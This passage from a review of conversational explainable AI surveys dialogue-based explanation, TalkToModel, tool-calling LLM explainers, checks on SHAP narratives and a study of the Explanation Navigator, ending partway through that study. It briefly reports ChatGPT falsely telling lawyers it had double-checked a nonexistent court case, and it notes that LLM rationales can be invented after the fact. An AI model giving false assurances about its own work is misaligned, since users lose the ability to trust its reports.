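In Miller's account, the explainer chooses what to say to suit the listener. *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that both people build the explanation as they talk. Its two main concepts are monitoring, in which the explainer watches for signs of what the listener has understood, and scaffolding, which is giving the help the listener needs at that point. Rohlfing and colleagues criticise the common view that an explanation is complete once it accurately describes a system's internals, because they think this view takes too little account of the person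 receiving the explanation.

Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that timing, tone and the history of a conversation are part of an explanation, not just its presentation. In one of their scenarios, an invented student gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times because she misreads which term to isolate first. An AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time, whereas a human tutor would notice the pattern and try something else. The paper's three scenarios are composites meant to provoke research, so they illustrate the claim without testing it.

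*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, provides better evidence about how people share the work of explaining. Berman analysed 12 medical dialogues from Norwegian consultations, a Swedish textbook and recordings of American anaesthesiologists. In one, a doctor proposes a chest X-ray and the patient asks why. The doctor says that her blood oxygen is a bit low. She asks how low, and the doctor says that it is 93%, when he or she would expect at least 95%. The patient gets to the suspicion behind the proposal with her third question, when she asks whether this could mean that her lungs are working poorly.

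Berman also found that the speakers often left out a premise of their argument and relied on the listener to supply it. The listener could not always tell whether the missing premise was about a cause or a statistical pattern, whether a lower reading was always worse, or whether two reasons counted separately or only together. An attribution chart leaves out the same information, and earlier sections described people misreading charts on each of these points. Ordinary conversation is therefore no more complete than a chart, but it lets the patient ask about whatever is missing.

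Twelve dialogues can't show how common these habits are, especially since Berman found the Norwegian ones by searching for the word "why". The dialogues also include behaviour that nobody should copy into software. The doctor called the low reading "terribly unspecific" and described the X-ray as routine, and Berman thinks the doctor was avoiding the question to keep from worrying the patient.

### The argument and its premises

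The case for dialogue as a cure for over-reading needs four premises:

1. Readers of an explanation have further questions.
2. A static chart can't answer them.
3. Readers who get no answer fill the gap with guesses.
4. A dialogue can answer the questions or correct the guesses.

There is good evidence that many readers have further questions. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of people who design AI products, one designer said that once users trust a system, their questions go "from broad to ultra-specific". Berman describes a tool at the Swedish public employment service that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It lists ten factors behind each assessment, such as city of residence, without explaining how they contributed. One caseworker complained of not understanding "what tilts the scale" when the answer is no.

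But the people who most need correcting may not have any questions. In the study by Xuan, Small and colleagues, people who over-read an importance chart were more confident than those who saw its limits. An applicant who is sure her chart means she should pay down her cards has no reason to ask whether it does, so a dialogue that only answers questions would not correct her.

Miller describes one way to address this, the philosopher Douglas Walton's examination dialogue, in which the explainer tests whether the listener has understood. The listener has to answer new questions that depend on the facts, rather than just repeat them. A bank's system could ask the applicant to predict how her score would change if she halved her credit use, then run the model and show her the result. Adding this kind of test makes the system harder to build.

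As the accounts scorecard illustrated, a static chart can't show what would happen with a different input. A designer could add ICE curves and counterfactuals to the page, but with six features, readers could ask far more questions than one page could cover.

Experiments described earlier partly support the premise about guessing. People invented stories to fit charts with rearranged names, and gave definite answers where the chart supported none. None of these experiments compared people who could get an answer with people who couldn't, so they don't show that the lack of an answer caused the guessing. Some participants may have misunderstood the chart instead.

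The premise that a dialogue can correct these mistakes is the least certain, and it needs its own experiments. In 2024, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested dashboards where people could already find answers to many follow-up questions, but people who used them were no more accurate than people with fixed charts. If dialogue does better, it will have to do so by helping people ask the right question or by giving them information they didn't think to ask for.

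### What 26 practitioners wanted

The best-known evidence that practitioners want dialogue comes from interviews in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack and colleagues. They spoke for 30 minutes each with 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. The doctors used explanations to understand models that diagnose conditions from diabetes to rare cancers. Sixteen of the 26 participants had more than a year's experience with explanation tools, and the rest had about six months or more.

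All of them looked at the top five to eight features for each prediction of interest. Twenty-one also checked the sign of certain features, for instance whether salary counted for or against a loan, and 19 compared features by sign, rank and size. Everyone liked getting some understanding of a deep learning model, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction.

Their complaints were mostly about what happened next:

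| What they disliked | Number of 26 |
|---|---:|
| They could not have a conversation with the explanation | 25 |
| They could not follow up on an explanation | 24 |
| They could not tell how accurate the explanation was | 24 |
| They could not ask their own questions | 23 |
| The tools did little to explain predictions for subgroups | 21 |

One participant found it "extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation". Another said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!"

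Many imagined talking to the model as they would to a colleague, asking why it had reached a diagnosis or risk assessment. They wanted to do this without writing code (24 of 26), to hear how accurate each explanation was (24), to ask follow-up questions that built on earlier ones (23) and to get answers in real time (21). Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

The researchers turned these wishes into five design principles:

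- **Interact appropriately:** understand a series of requests and match each to a suitable explanation.
- **Respond appropriately:** give informative and satisfying reasons for the model's decisions, in context.
- **Calibrate the responses:** report reliably how much confidence each explanation deserves.
- **Reduce the overhead:** spare people from writing code, and make the model easier to understand than before.
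- **Consider the context:** interpret each question in the light of earlier questions and answers.

Calibration comes closest to addressing over-reading, but it concerns whether an explanation is accurate, and people can over-read an accurate one. None of the principles requires the system to indicate when a question falls outside an explanation's scope. Letting the system choose the method also carries a risk, because LIME and SHAP often give different answers, and a user who sees only one won't find out when they differ.

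The paper illustrates the gap with an invented conversation in which a user asks why a model gives some women over 65 a high risk of lung cancer. The system answers that they are mostly smokers, but also that they live in large cities, and reports high confidence in this explanation. The user is surprised that city life matters so much, and the system replies that changing this feature can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 women.

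That reply is useful because it reports a direct test of the model, which a bar chart doesn't contain. But the user may have been wondering whether living in a city raises the risk of cancer, or whether the model had learned something spurious from its data. Testing whether predictions flip can't answer either question, though she could easily think it had.

### What the interviews can support

These interviews are good evidence that people who use attributions at work are dissatisfied with them, but much weaker evidence that dialogue would help people understand models. The participants described a product they wanted, and nobody tested whether it improved their understanding. Preference can be a poor guide to what helps people. In the experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

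Everyone in the sample also already used explanation tools regularly. A loan officer who had given up on SHAP, or an applicant who had never seen an attribution chart, might want something quite different.

Only 11 of the 26 participants said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none said so of any other method, although all had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. The 21 who said they checked the sign of a feature may therefore have been reading a SHAP value correctly, as the feature's share of the gap between the prediction and a baseline, or incorrectly, as advice about which way to change the feature. The interviews don't show which. The participants' wish to ask questions is understandable in either case, but someone who doesn't know what a SHAP value measures may also misunderstand the answer.

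The paper gives the number of people who wanted dialogue as 24 in one place and 25 in another. The most likely explanation is that 24 people raised the idea themselves and one of the other two agreed when the interviewers asked. The difference does not affect the result.

Static explanations could address some of the complaints. A chart could display a measure of its own accuracy, if researchers had a reliable one, and a report could include charts for subgroups. The complaints about follow-up and custom questions do call for dialogue, because nobody can prepare all the answers in advance.

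### Three objections

People may trust a fluent answer more than they should. Mathur and Desai, who support conversational explanation, raise this problem themselves. In one of their scenarios, a travel assistant says it recommended a destination because the user had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. The user is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant put the reason together afterwards. A bar chart, by contrast, looks technical enough to make some people cautious.

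Older research suggests the risk is real. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people read accounts of a car accident. People later remembered an account's false presuppositions as facts when it came from a neutral bystander, but not when it came from the driver. People who see a bank's software as neutral may be equally uncritical of it, though Miller also expects some to distrust a system they think is trying to win their trust.

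Supporters of dialogue can reply that a conversation also lets people check an explanation. The traveller could ask what the assistant would have recommended without the child. This helps only if the system answers by running the model again, instead of composing another plausible sentence, and if it can also give no answer. Berman rewrote the X-ray conversation as one between a patient and a computer. When the patient asks what might be causing her low oxygen, the computer says that it has no information about the causes. A bank's system could respond the same way to an applicant who asks whether paying off her cards would make her more likely to repay a loan.

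Another problem with comparing the model to a colleague is that it suggests the model has reasons of the kind a person has. If a colleague wants to refuse the applicant, the loan officer can tell him that the applicant missed her payments while she was in hospital, and he can see why this matters and change his mind. The bank's model can't take this into account, because none of its six inputs records illness, even if a chatbot apologises convincingly for her trouble. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* describes a model as "accountable" in the sense that anyone can ask it to justify a decision. But a colleague who makes bad decisions can also lose his job. A model can't take responsibility in that way, and the bank remains accountable for what its model does.

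Human colleagues are not ideal explainers either. Berman cites psychological research in which people gave unreliable accounts of their own judgements, and points out that professionals sometimes give a respectable argument instead of the real basis for a decision. In one of his invented cases, a caseworker refuses a man's application for sickness benefit and writes that he could do other work. The real reason is that the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms, because of repeated reports of welfare fraud in his neighbourhood. A model whose workings people can inspect could do better. Comparing a model to a colleague is a reasonable way to describe how people would like to ask it questions, but a bad guide to what the answers mean.

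The most serious objection is that talking about an unfaithful attribution doesn't make it faithful. In the earlier loan-amount example, LIME's explanations showed a larger loan either helping or hurting the applicant, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. A dialogue system that used LIME would turn one of these results into a confident sentence. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* acknowledges that such faults would probably carry over. It lists explanations that change after tiny changes to a case, settings that are hard to choose, and results that differ from run to run. Because of this last fault, a user who asked the same question twice could get different answers.

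A dialogue system doesn't have to answer every question with an attribution. If an applicant asks what would happen with a loan of £5,000, the system can run the model with that amount and report the output, which involves no approximation.

Berman responds by changing the model. He works with generalised linear models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a prediction such as a probability. He developed a method that turns such a model into short arguments with unstated premises, like the ones doctors use, and proved conditions under which the conclusions people would naturally draw from these arguments match how the model works. In a workshop about a tool for spinal surgery, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. The result is encouraging but comes from a design workshop and applies to models simple enough to explain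 faithfully.

Berman rejects letting a large language model explain its own decisions, although this seems easier. Such a model can produce a reason on request, but it may reconstruct that reason after the decision. He gives the example of two American lawyers who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a court case it had cited was real. This was the kind of follow-up question that supporters of dialogue recommend, but ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case existed, which was false.

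### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller later argued that decision-support tools should often stop giving a recommendation and then explaining it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". Miller proposed evaluative AI as a different way to involve people in the reasoning. The person names the options worth considering, and the system supplies evidence for and against each.

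A conversation about a recommendation still starts from the model's answer. The loan officer can question a refusal, but only after the system has recommended it. With evaluative AI, he would compare the evidence for repayment and for default and reach his own conclusion.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight of a piece of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$ is

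$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 30% of borrowers who defaulted had at least three late payments, but only 10% of those who repaid did. Having at least three late payments has a weight of $\ln 3$, or about +1.1, in favour of default. If 12% of defaulters and 24% of repayers had spent nine years in the same job, that has a weight of $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.7, so it counts against default. The officer would see both weights without a verdict.

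In experiments, people using this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they under-relied on the AI slightly more than people who saw a recommendation. When Bansal and colleagues showed participants evidence for both answers, overall accuracy did not improve. The results may differ because those participants still saw the AI's recommendation, though the tasks also differed.

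*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* says that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that some decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, so the approach suits high-stakes work in which people have time to think. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may remain the best approach for decisions made at scale. That may well apply to a bank with thousands of applications a day.

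It also doesn't prevent some over-reading. Miller expects feature importance to be one of the tools that supply the evidence, and people could misread those scores as they do now. The officer can't tell from a weight of +1.1 for late payments what the applicant's risk would be with one fewer late payment. The refused applicant also has no options to compare, because the bank has already decided.

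The two proposals can work together. In one of Berman's medical dialogues, two anaesthesiologists disagree about whether to pass a breathing tube through the patient's nose or mouth. Berman rewrote part of it so that a computer recommends the nose. When the user asks, the computer also gives evidence against its recommendation, confirming that the patient's large airway is a reason to choose the mouth.

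### What European law requires

People affected by an automated decision can also have a legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what someone refused credit by an automated process must be told. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", yet the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good.

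In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their personal data the process used, so that they can give their own view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

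The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. It did not require a conversation, and a letter could give this information for a few changes chosen in advance. A dialogue could give it for the changes the person asks about. The refused applicant's SHAP chart does not show whether any change in her data would have changed the result.

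## How explanation dialogue systems work

Someone has to run the lender's model on altered data to tell a refused loan applicant whether the alteration would have changed the result. A dialogue system can do this while the applicant waits. Most such systems interpret the question, choose an explanation method, run it on the real model, put the result into words, and keep track of the conversation so that they can interpret the next question.

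### One exchange, step by step

The accounts scorecard gives 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0 points for one, two, three, four and five credit accounts, and the average is 8. Suppose an applicant with five accounts asks why her score is so low, and then asks what would happen if she had three.

| Step | Why the score is low | What three accounts would do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Explain this applicant's score | Same applicant, but with three accounts |
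| Choose a method | Attribution | What-if calculation |
| Run the model | Her record gets 0 points, and the background averages 8 | Her record with 3 in place of 5 gets 20 points |
| Put it into words | Holding five accounts puts her 8 points below average | She would score 20 points more |
| Keep the context | Her record and the accounts feature | The changed record as well |

The system has to run the model again to give the second answer. If it reused the attribution, it might answer that she could gain 8 points, but the right answer is 20. On another card, which gives 0, 20, 0, 20 and 0 points, the average is also 8 and her contribution is also −8, but moving to three accounts would gain her nothing. The first answer would be the same for both cards, so the system can't work out the second answer from the first.

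*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates its proposal with a loan dialogue that follows the same pattern. The applicant learns that her income had a SHAP value of −0.25, then asks what a higher income would do. She probably thinks she is asking for more detail, but the system has to do a different calculation.

### TalkToModel

The early reference system is TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues built for models that classify tabular data and described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022). Three of these researchers had also worked on the interviews that produced the five design principles for dialogue.

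TalkToModel translates each question into a small formal language. A question about the three most important features for people over 35 becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The language has operations for most things a person might ask about a model:

| Purpose | Operations |
|---|---|
| Explain | Feature importance, the top few features, the rank of one feature, interactions, counterfactuals, patterns in the model's mistakes |
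| Predict | Predicted class, probability, wrong predictions, accuracy |
| Work with data | Select a group, change a feature's value, count cases, calculate statistics |
| Describe | Summarise the data or model, define a term |
| Use the conversation | Retrieve the last group selected or the last operation |

Operations can be combined, so changing a feature and then asking for the probability gives a what-if answer. If the user asks what would happen if "they" were 20 years older, the system looks back for the last group the user selected. Slack and colleagues checked the language against a bank of 31 typical questions about AI systems and found that it could express 30.

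A language model called T5 does the translation. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with blanks for feature names and values, and the system fills the blanks from a new dataset to produce 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. As T5 writes a translation, the software sets the probability of any ungrammatical next word to zero. Every translation therefore runs, but it may request something the user didn't ask for.

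Once the operations have run, the system inserts their results into prewritten sentences. T5 writes none of the answer.

### How TalkToModel chooses an attribution

LIME and SHAP can rank features differently, so TalkToModel calculates five candidate attributions: LIME with four neighbourhood widths, and KernelSHAP. It tests each one by disturbing the features that the attribution ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. The score is

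$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m_k)\bigr|$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for the case, $m_k$ selects the $k$ features with the largest attributions, and $\epsilon_n$ is a small random disturbance applied to those features only. The system uses 10,000 disturbances and lets $k$ run up to half the number of features. The attribution with the highest score wins, and if two scores are nearly equal, the system prefers the one that changes less when the case changes slightly.

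Slack and colleagues report that this selection beat each fixed method in most comparisons. On diabetes data, perturbing the features it ranked highest changed predictions by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and 0.072 for the best version of LIME. But this test is very similar to the rule used to select the attributions, so they were likely to do well on it.

The rule has two other weaknesses. It ignores signs, so an attribution with every sign reversed would get the same score. It also favors attributions that reflect sensitivity to small changes near the case, which SHAP values don't measure, so it can choose LIME over SHAP even when the SHAP values are accurate by SHAP's own definition. And because the chosen method can differ from case to case, a user who compares two applicants may unknowingly be comparing a LIME coefficient with a SHAP value.

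### How often it understood the question

Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three prediction tasks, paid online workers to rephrase them, and discarded poor rewrites. That left between 146 and about 200 questions per task. They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the intended one exactly. The largest T5 model got these results:

| Task | Familiar combinations of operations | New combinations | All questions |
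|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| German credit | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |

Later papers usually quote the best of the three results, 76.8%. On German credit, the task most like the loan example, the system mistranslated more than a third of the questions. Some mistranslations may do little harm, but others lead the system to give a fluent, correct answer to a question the user didn't ask.

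### What its user study measured

Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no machine learning training, and 13 machine learning practitioners. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with one tool and five similar questions with the other. They could also answer "could not determine".

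| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | ML practitioners, dashboard | ML practitioners, TalkToModel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave an answer | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct when they answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct out of all questions (calculated) | about 49% | about 79% | about 46% | about 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. Only seven of the 13 practitioners agreed, and one said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

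These large differences show that people could get answers from TalkToModel much more easily. But the questions were about details such as the rank of the age feature for patient 188, or the probability of diabetes if patient 293's body mass index fell by five. Participants could type such questions into the chat almost word for word and copy the replies. Every question had an answer in both tools, so "could not determine" was never correct and the study couldn't detect over-reading.

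### Dialogue about language models

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that classify text, such as a detector of offensive posts. The features are words, so an attribution lists the words that contributed most to a label. Users can also ask for similar examples, for edits that would flip the label, or for small changes that would cause the model to make a mistake.

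InterroLang handles unclear questions better than its predecessor. It asks for clarification when several interpretations seem likely or the user hasn't said which text to explain. Its best parser matched 79% to 84% of the questions that participants typed in the user study, which are a more realistic test than rewritten questions.

InterroLang also added free-text rationales, in which a separate language model receives the text and the predicted label and writes a justification. Ten students rated the system's individual answers and found 62.5% of the rationales helpful, compared with 42% of the local feature attributions and 27% of the counterfactuals. Of these three, only the rationales are produced without examining the classifier, so a rationale may give a plausible reason for the label that differs from what the classifier used.

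In another test, six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, guessed the classifier's label after reading explanations. They were right 94.7% of the time with rationales and 91.4% with word attributions. The rationales may have scored well because a text written to justify the label "offensive" gives the label away, so readers can guess it without understanding the classifier.

### Language models that call tools

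Newer language models can translate questions into function calls without special training. The developer gives the language model a list of functions, each with a description and the arguments it needs. The language model returns the name of a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. For the second question in the accounts example, the language model would request a what-if calculation with accounts set to 3.

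In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) used this design to explain forecasts of a building's energy use. Their best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose exactly the right functions and arguments for 93% to 94% of questions, while others did so for 74% to 79%. They present this as an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8%, and it probably is, but the two systems were tested on different questions. Language models wrote most of the new questions, with manual corrections. Three energy experts answered all 15 questions correctly with the system, and 14 of 15 with a dashboard.

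Other recent systems use tools in a similar way. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), several language models share the work of explaining controllers that learned by trial and error. The system matched questions about a set of connected water tanks to suitable explanation tools. Xuan and colleagues let a language model choose the explanation but not generate its values, to reduce the risk of fabrication. They later extended this system into the Explanation Navigator.

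The strictest version is in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), where the language model never receives the results. It writes a sentence about what it will do and requests the functions, and the software displays their output in fixed templates. This keeps patient data away from the company that runs the language model and prevents the language model from misquoting results, but it also means the language model can't help users interpret them. One participant who asked for the single most important factor complained of getting a ranked table.

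Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns about a heart disease model. The best, a version of Gemma 4, made exactly the right request 90% of the time, and the worst 72%. The mistakes are informative:

- When the user hadn't named a patient, some language models silently picked patient 0 or patient 1. The user would then see an accurate explanation of the wrong person.
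- When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, the best language model handled 13 of 15 cases correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handled two.
- Some treated questions about treatment as requests for data and ran explanations of the patient's prediction, which can't show what treatment would do.

They then compared the chat system with a dashboard, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite because it was easier to deploy. Only five people with healthcare backgrounds gave usable responses. When asked which feature mattered most for a particular patient, four of the five answered correctly with the chat system, but all five named the top feature in the global ranking when they used the dashboard. The chat system had an advantage on this question because it showed only that patient's explanation. However, one participant named Gemini as the model that predicted heart disease. Someone who makes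 that mistake might judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes.

### Letting the language model write the answer

*Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) argues against TalkToModel's templates because a language model without them can give richer answers that suit the situation. However, removing the templates reduces control over what the system writes. According to *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), templates produce rigid text, while language models write fluently but are prone to making things up.

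How much this matters depends on whether the language model has results to work from. The answer about three accounts could go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the applicant might hear | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | 10 points more | The system calculated three *fewer* accounts, which leaves two |
| Wrong method | 8 points more | It reused the attribution |
| Invented number | 15 points more | It ran nothing |
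| Unsupported gloss | 20 points more, because people with three accounts manage money better | It ran the model correctly and added a reason of its own |

TalkToModel and the strict system of Barbu and colleagues can misread a question or choose the wrong method, but they can't invent a result. Their templates can still include an interpretation written by a developer. In one of TalkToModel's sample answers, body mass index has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, and the template adds that it is "highly important". Rank alone doesn't show that, because the top feature could matter far more than all the others.

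A language model that reads the results and writes its own answer can make all four errors. A model that has no tools and sees only the applicant's record and her SHAP values is less reliable, because it can report the −8 correctly but can only guess about three accounts.

### Turning SHAP values into prose

Some systems write an account of the SHAP values instead of holding a conversation. They write and check it much as a dialogue system does in its last step. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) give a language model a table with each feature's value, average, description and SHAP value, and ask for at most ten sentences about the four most important features.

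A second program then checks the text:

1. A language model reads only the text and extracts each feature's rank, its sign and any value mentioned.
2. Simple code compares these with the SHAP table.
3. The writer receives a list of mismatches and revises.

He and Martens started with 100 narratives from an older language model, choosing the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number that failed the check fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The simplest set-up did best, and adding an agent to improve the flow of the text made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets.

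The checker also makes mistakes, sometimes misreading a correct narrative and reporting an error. Having five language models vote on the extraction usually helped. He and Martens did not count how often the checker passed a faulty narrative, because an earlier validation had found no such cases. Vague wording also passes easily, since the checker accepts "many" in place of a number.

Other checks cover different faults. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires the baseline, the cited contributions and the remainder to add up to the stated prediction, and every number in the text to come from that sum. It also checks whether the cited features are influential and whether the recommended action is correct. *NEURON* (2026) measures how much of the total SHAP attribution a clinical narrative covers, and reports 94%, but a narrative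 with high coverage could still describe the features wrongly. Code is better than a language model for checking the arithmetic, because language models that grade explanations agree with people on broad qualities but are weaker at verifying numbers, according to research cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

### When the numbers are right and the text is not

A narrative that matches the SHAP table can still contain false statements. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain adverse decisions about 400 people in credit, employment and education. Certain feature values triggered plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups got less accurate explanations. When the prompt revealed a characteristic such as sex or race, the language models also explained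 less to some disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the characteristics mostly removed the differences in how much the models explained and how negatively they described people, but neither was enough alone.

Their prompts also include the average value of each feature among accepted applicants for comparison. In one narrative, an applicant reads that the 48-month loan requested is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The comparison is easy to understand, but it can suggest advice that the model doesn't support. Suppose a lender uses the accounts card that gives 0, 20, 0, 20 and 0 points, and approves everyone with 20 points. Approved applicants hold two or four accounts, so their average is three. An applicant could correctly be told that her five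 accounts lowered her score by 8 points and that approved applicants hold three on average. She would probably close two accounts and still get 0 points.

The system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* tries to catch such problems before the reader sees them. It stores the prediction and SHAP values in a record that later steps cannot alter. One language model plans the explanation for a patient, clinician or data scientist, another writes it, and a third reviews it, with at most two rounds of revision. The reviewer checks the text against the SHAP values and looks for causal claims and for advice on treatment or lifestyle. In one case, it rejected an explanation for a patient because the text listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, when both had lowered the predicted risk.

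A reviewer like this could delete a sentence that advised the applicant to close two accounts. It would have more trouble catching the problem with the narrative about averages, because that narrative gives no advice and contains no false number.

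## Whether conversation corrects misreadings

An accurate answer can leave a misreading in place. Suppose the refused applicant has concluded from the long bar for credit use that she should pay down her cards. She asks a dialogue system which feature matters most across all applicants. It correctly answers that income does, but she still believes that a long bar shows her what to change.

In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues reported the most direct test so far of whether conversation corrects such beliefs. They interviewed nine people, used what they learned to build the Explanation Navigator, and ran an experiment with 316 others.

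### Nine readers and three explanations

The nine interviewees had no formal training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card. They read about an applicant who scored 31 out of 100 when he needed 50. They then studied a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for him, one at a time, and answered the same four questions after each, using only that explanation.

No single explanation answers all four, so a careful reader would sometimes have to reply that the answer isn't there. The table shows how many of the nine drew an answer from an explanation that doesn't contain it:

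| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on his score? | contains it | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature count for or against him? | contains it | 4 | 6 |
| Would his score rise or fall if this feature increased? | 4 | 1 | contain it |
| What could he change to score 50? | 3 | contains it | contain it |

Participants generally read correctly what each explanation displayed, but made mistakes when they used it to answer other questions. One participant saw three negative contributions in the SHAP chart and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative contribution can equally belong to a value that is too high, as the accounts scorecard showed. With the ICE curves, all nine participants took the steepness or shape of a curve as a sign of the feature's importance and assumed that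 one applicant's curves would apply to others.

The bottom right cell is too favorable. Participants added up the gains from several ICE curves to reach 50, and Xuan and colleagues count this as a supported reading, but adding gains works only if the features don't interact. In the earlier lending model, Applicant A scored 0.30, and either fewer late payments or slightly lower credit use alone would have raised her score by 0.40. Adding the two gains gives a predicted score of 1.10, but her score would be 0.70 if she made both changes.

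### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky. They adapt the term from software, where an abstraction hides how something works so that programmers can ignore the details. The abstraction leaks when a programmer has to know one of those details to use it correctly.

An explanation likewise hides details that its reader sometimes needs. The refused applicant can find the longest bar in her chart without knowing how SHAP calculated it. But to find out what she should change, she would need to know that each bar is an average over many comparisons with other people's records, which the chart doesn't show. So she guesses how the chart works and reaches a confident answer based on that guess.

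Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on the question as well as the explanation. This account also suggests fixing leaks by telling readers the missing detail when they need it.

### More information was not enough

An obvious alternative is to give people the explanation that answers their question. Xuan and colleagues tried this twice with the same nine people.

Participants first saw all three explanations on one dashboard. Together the explanations answered all four questions, but people tended to choose the one they found easiest and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart, and took the agreement as proof that ICE curves can rank features. Another couldn't see what the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart were for, and relied on the ICE curves alone.

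Participants then used an ordinary conversational explainer, like those in the previous section. One was studying the applicant's SHAP chart when the system produced a global ranking, and found it "very confusing" that the two disagreed. The system had not explained that the chart covered one applicant and the ranking covered all applicants. Another participant read a SHAP chart but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important.

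Xuan and colleagues give examples of beliefs that survived but do not report how many people corrected themselves. The interviews therefore show how extra explanations can fail to correct a misreading, but not how often.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

Psychology research that Xuan and colleagues draw on has found a similar pattern with other mistaken beliefs. People who learn a correct fact often keep the misconception it contradicts, because new knowledge doesn't erase old knowledge. They are more likely to change their minds if they consider both ideas at once. Teachers apply this in refutation texts, which state a common mistake, explain why it is wrong and give the correct idea. These texts work better than simply telling people that they are wrong.

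The Explanation Navigator applies this method to charts in four steps. Suppose the refused applicant is looking at her SHAP chart and asks whether she should use less of her credit limit:

1. **Detect what she wants to know.** She wants to know how her score would respond to lower credit use.
2. **Check the chart's scope.** For each type of explanation, the system has a written entry on its purpose, how it is made and what nobody can infer from it. The entry for SHAP rules out predictions about changed values.
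3. **Disclose the limit.** The system tells her that the chart compares her present details with an average applicant's, so it can account for her current score but can't predict a new one.
4. **Show an explanation that fits.** It displays the ICE curve for credit use and tells her why this one can answer her question.

If the SHAP chart contains the answer to the user's question, the system gives it. Otherwise, it mentions only the limit that matters for her question, because a full list would leave her to work out which one applied. The chart stays on the screen next to the new explanation so that she can compare them.

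The Navigator uses a language model, GPT-5.1, to interpret each question. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 questions from the experiment and found that it had chosen a suitable tool for 83. Like other dialogue systems, the Navigator can't correct a misreading that the reader never asks about.

### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues gave about half of the participants SHAP charts and the rest ICE curves. For each type of explanation, they compared three groups. The first had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second could also use a chatbot that carried out the first three steps, up to disclosing the limit. The third had the full system.

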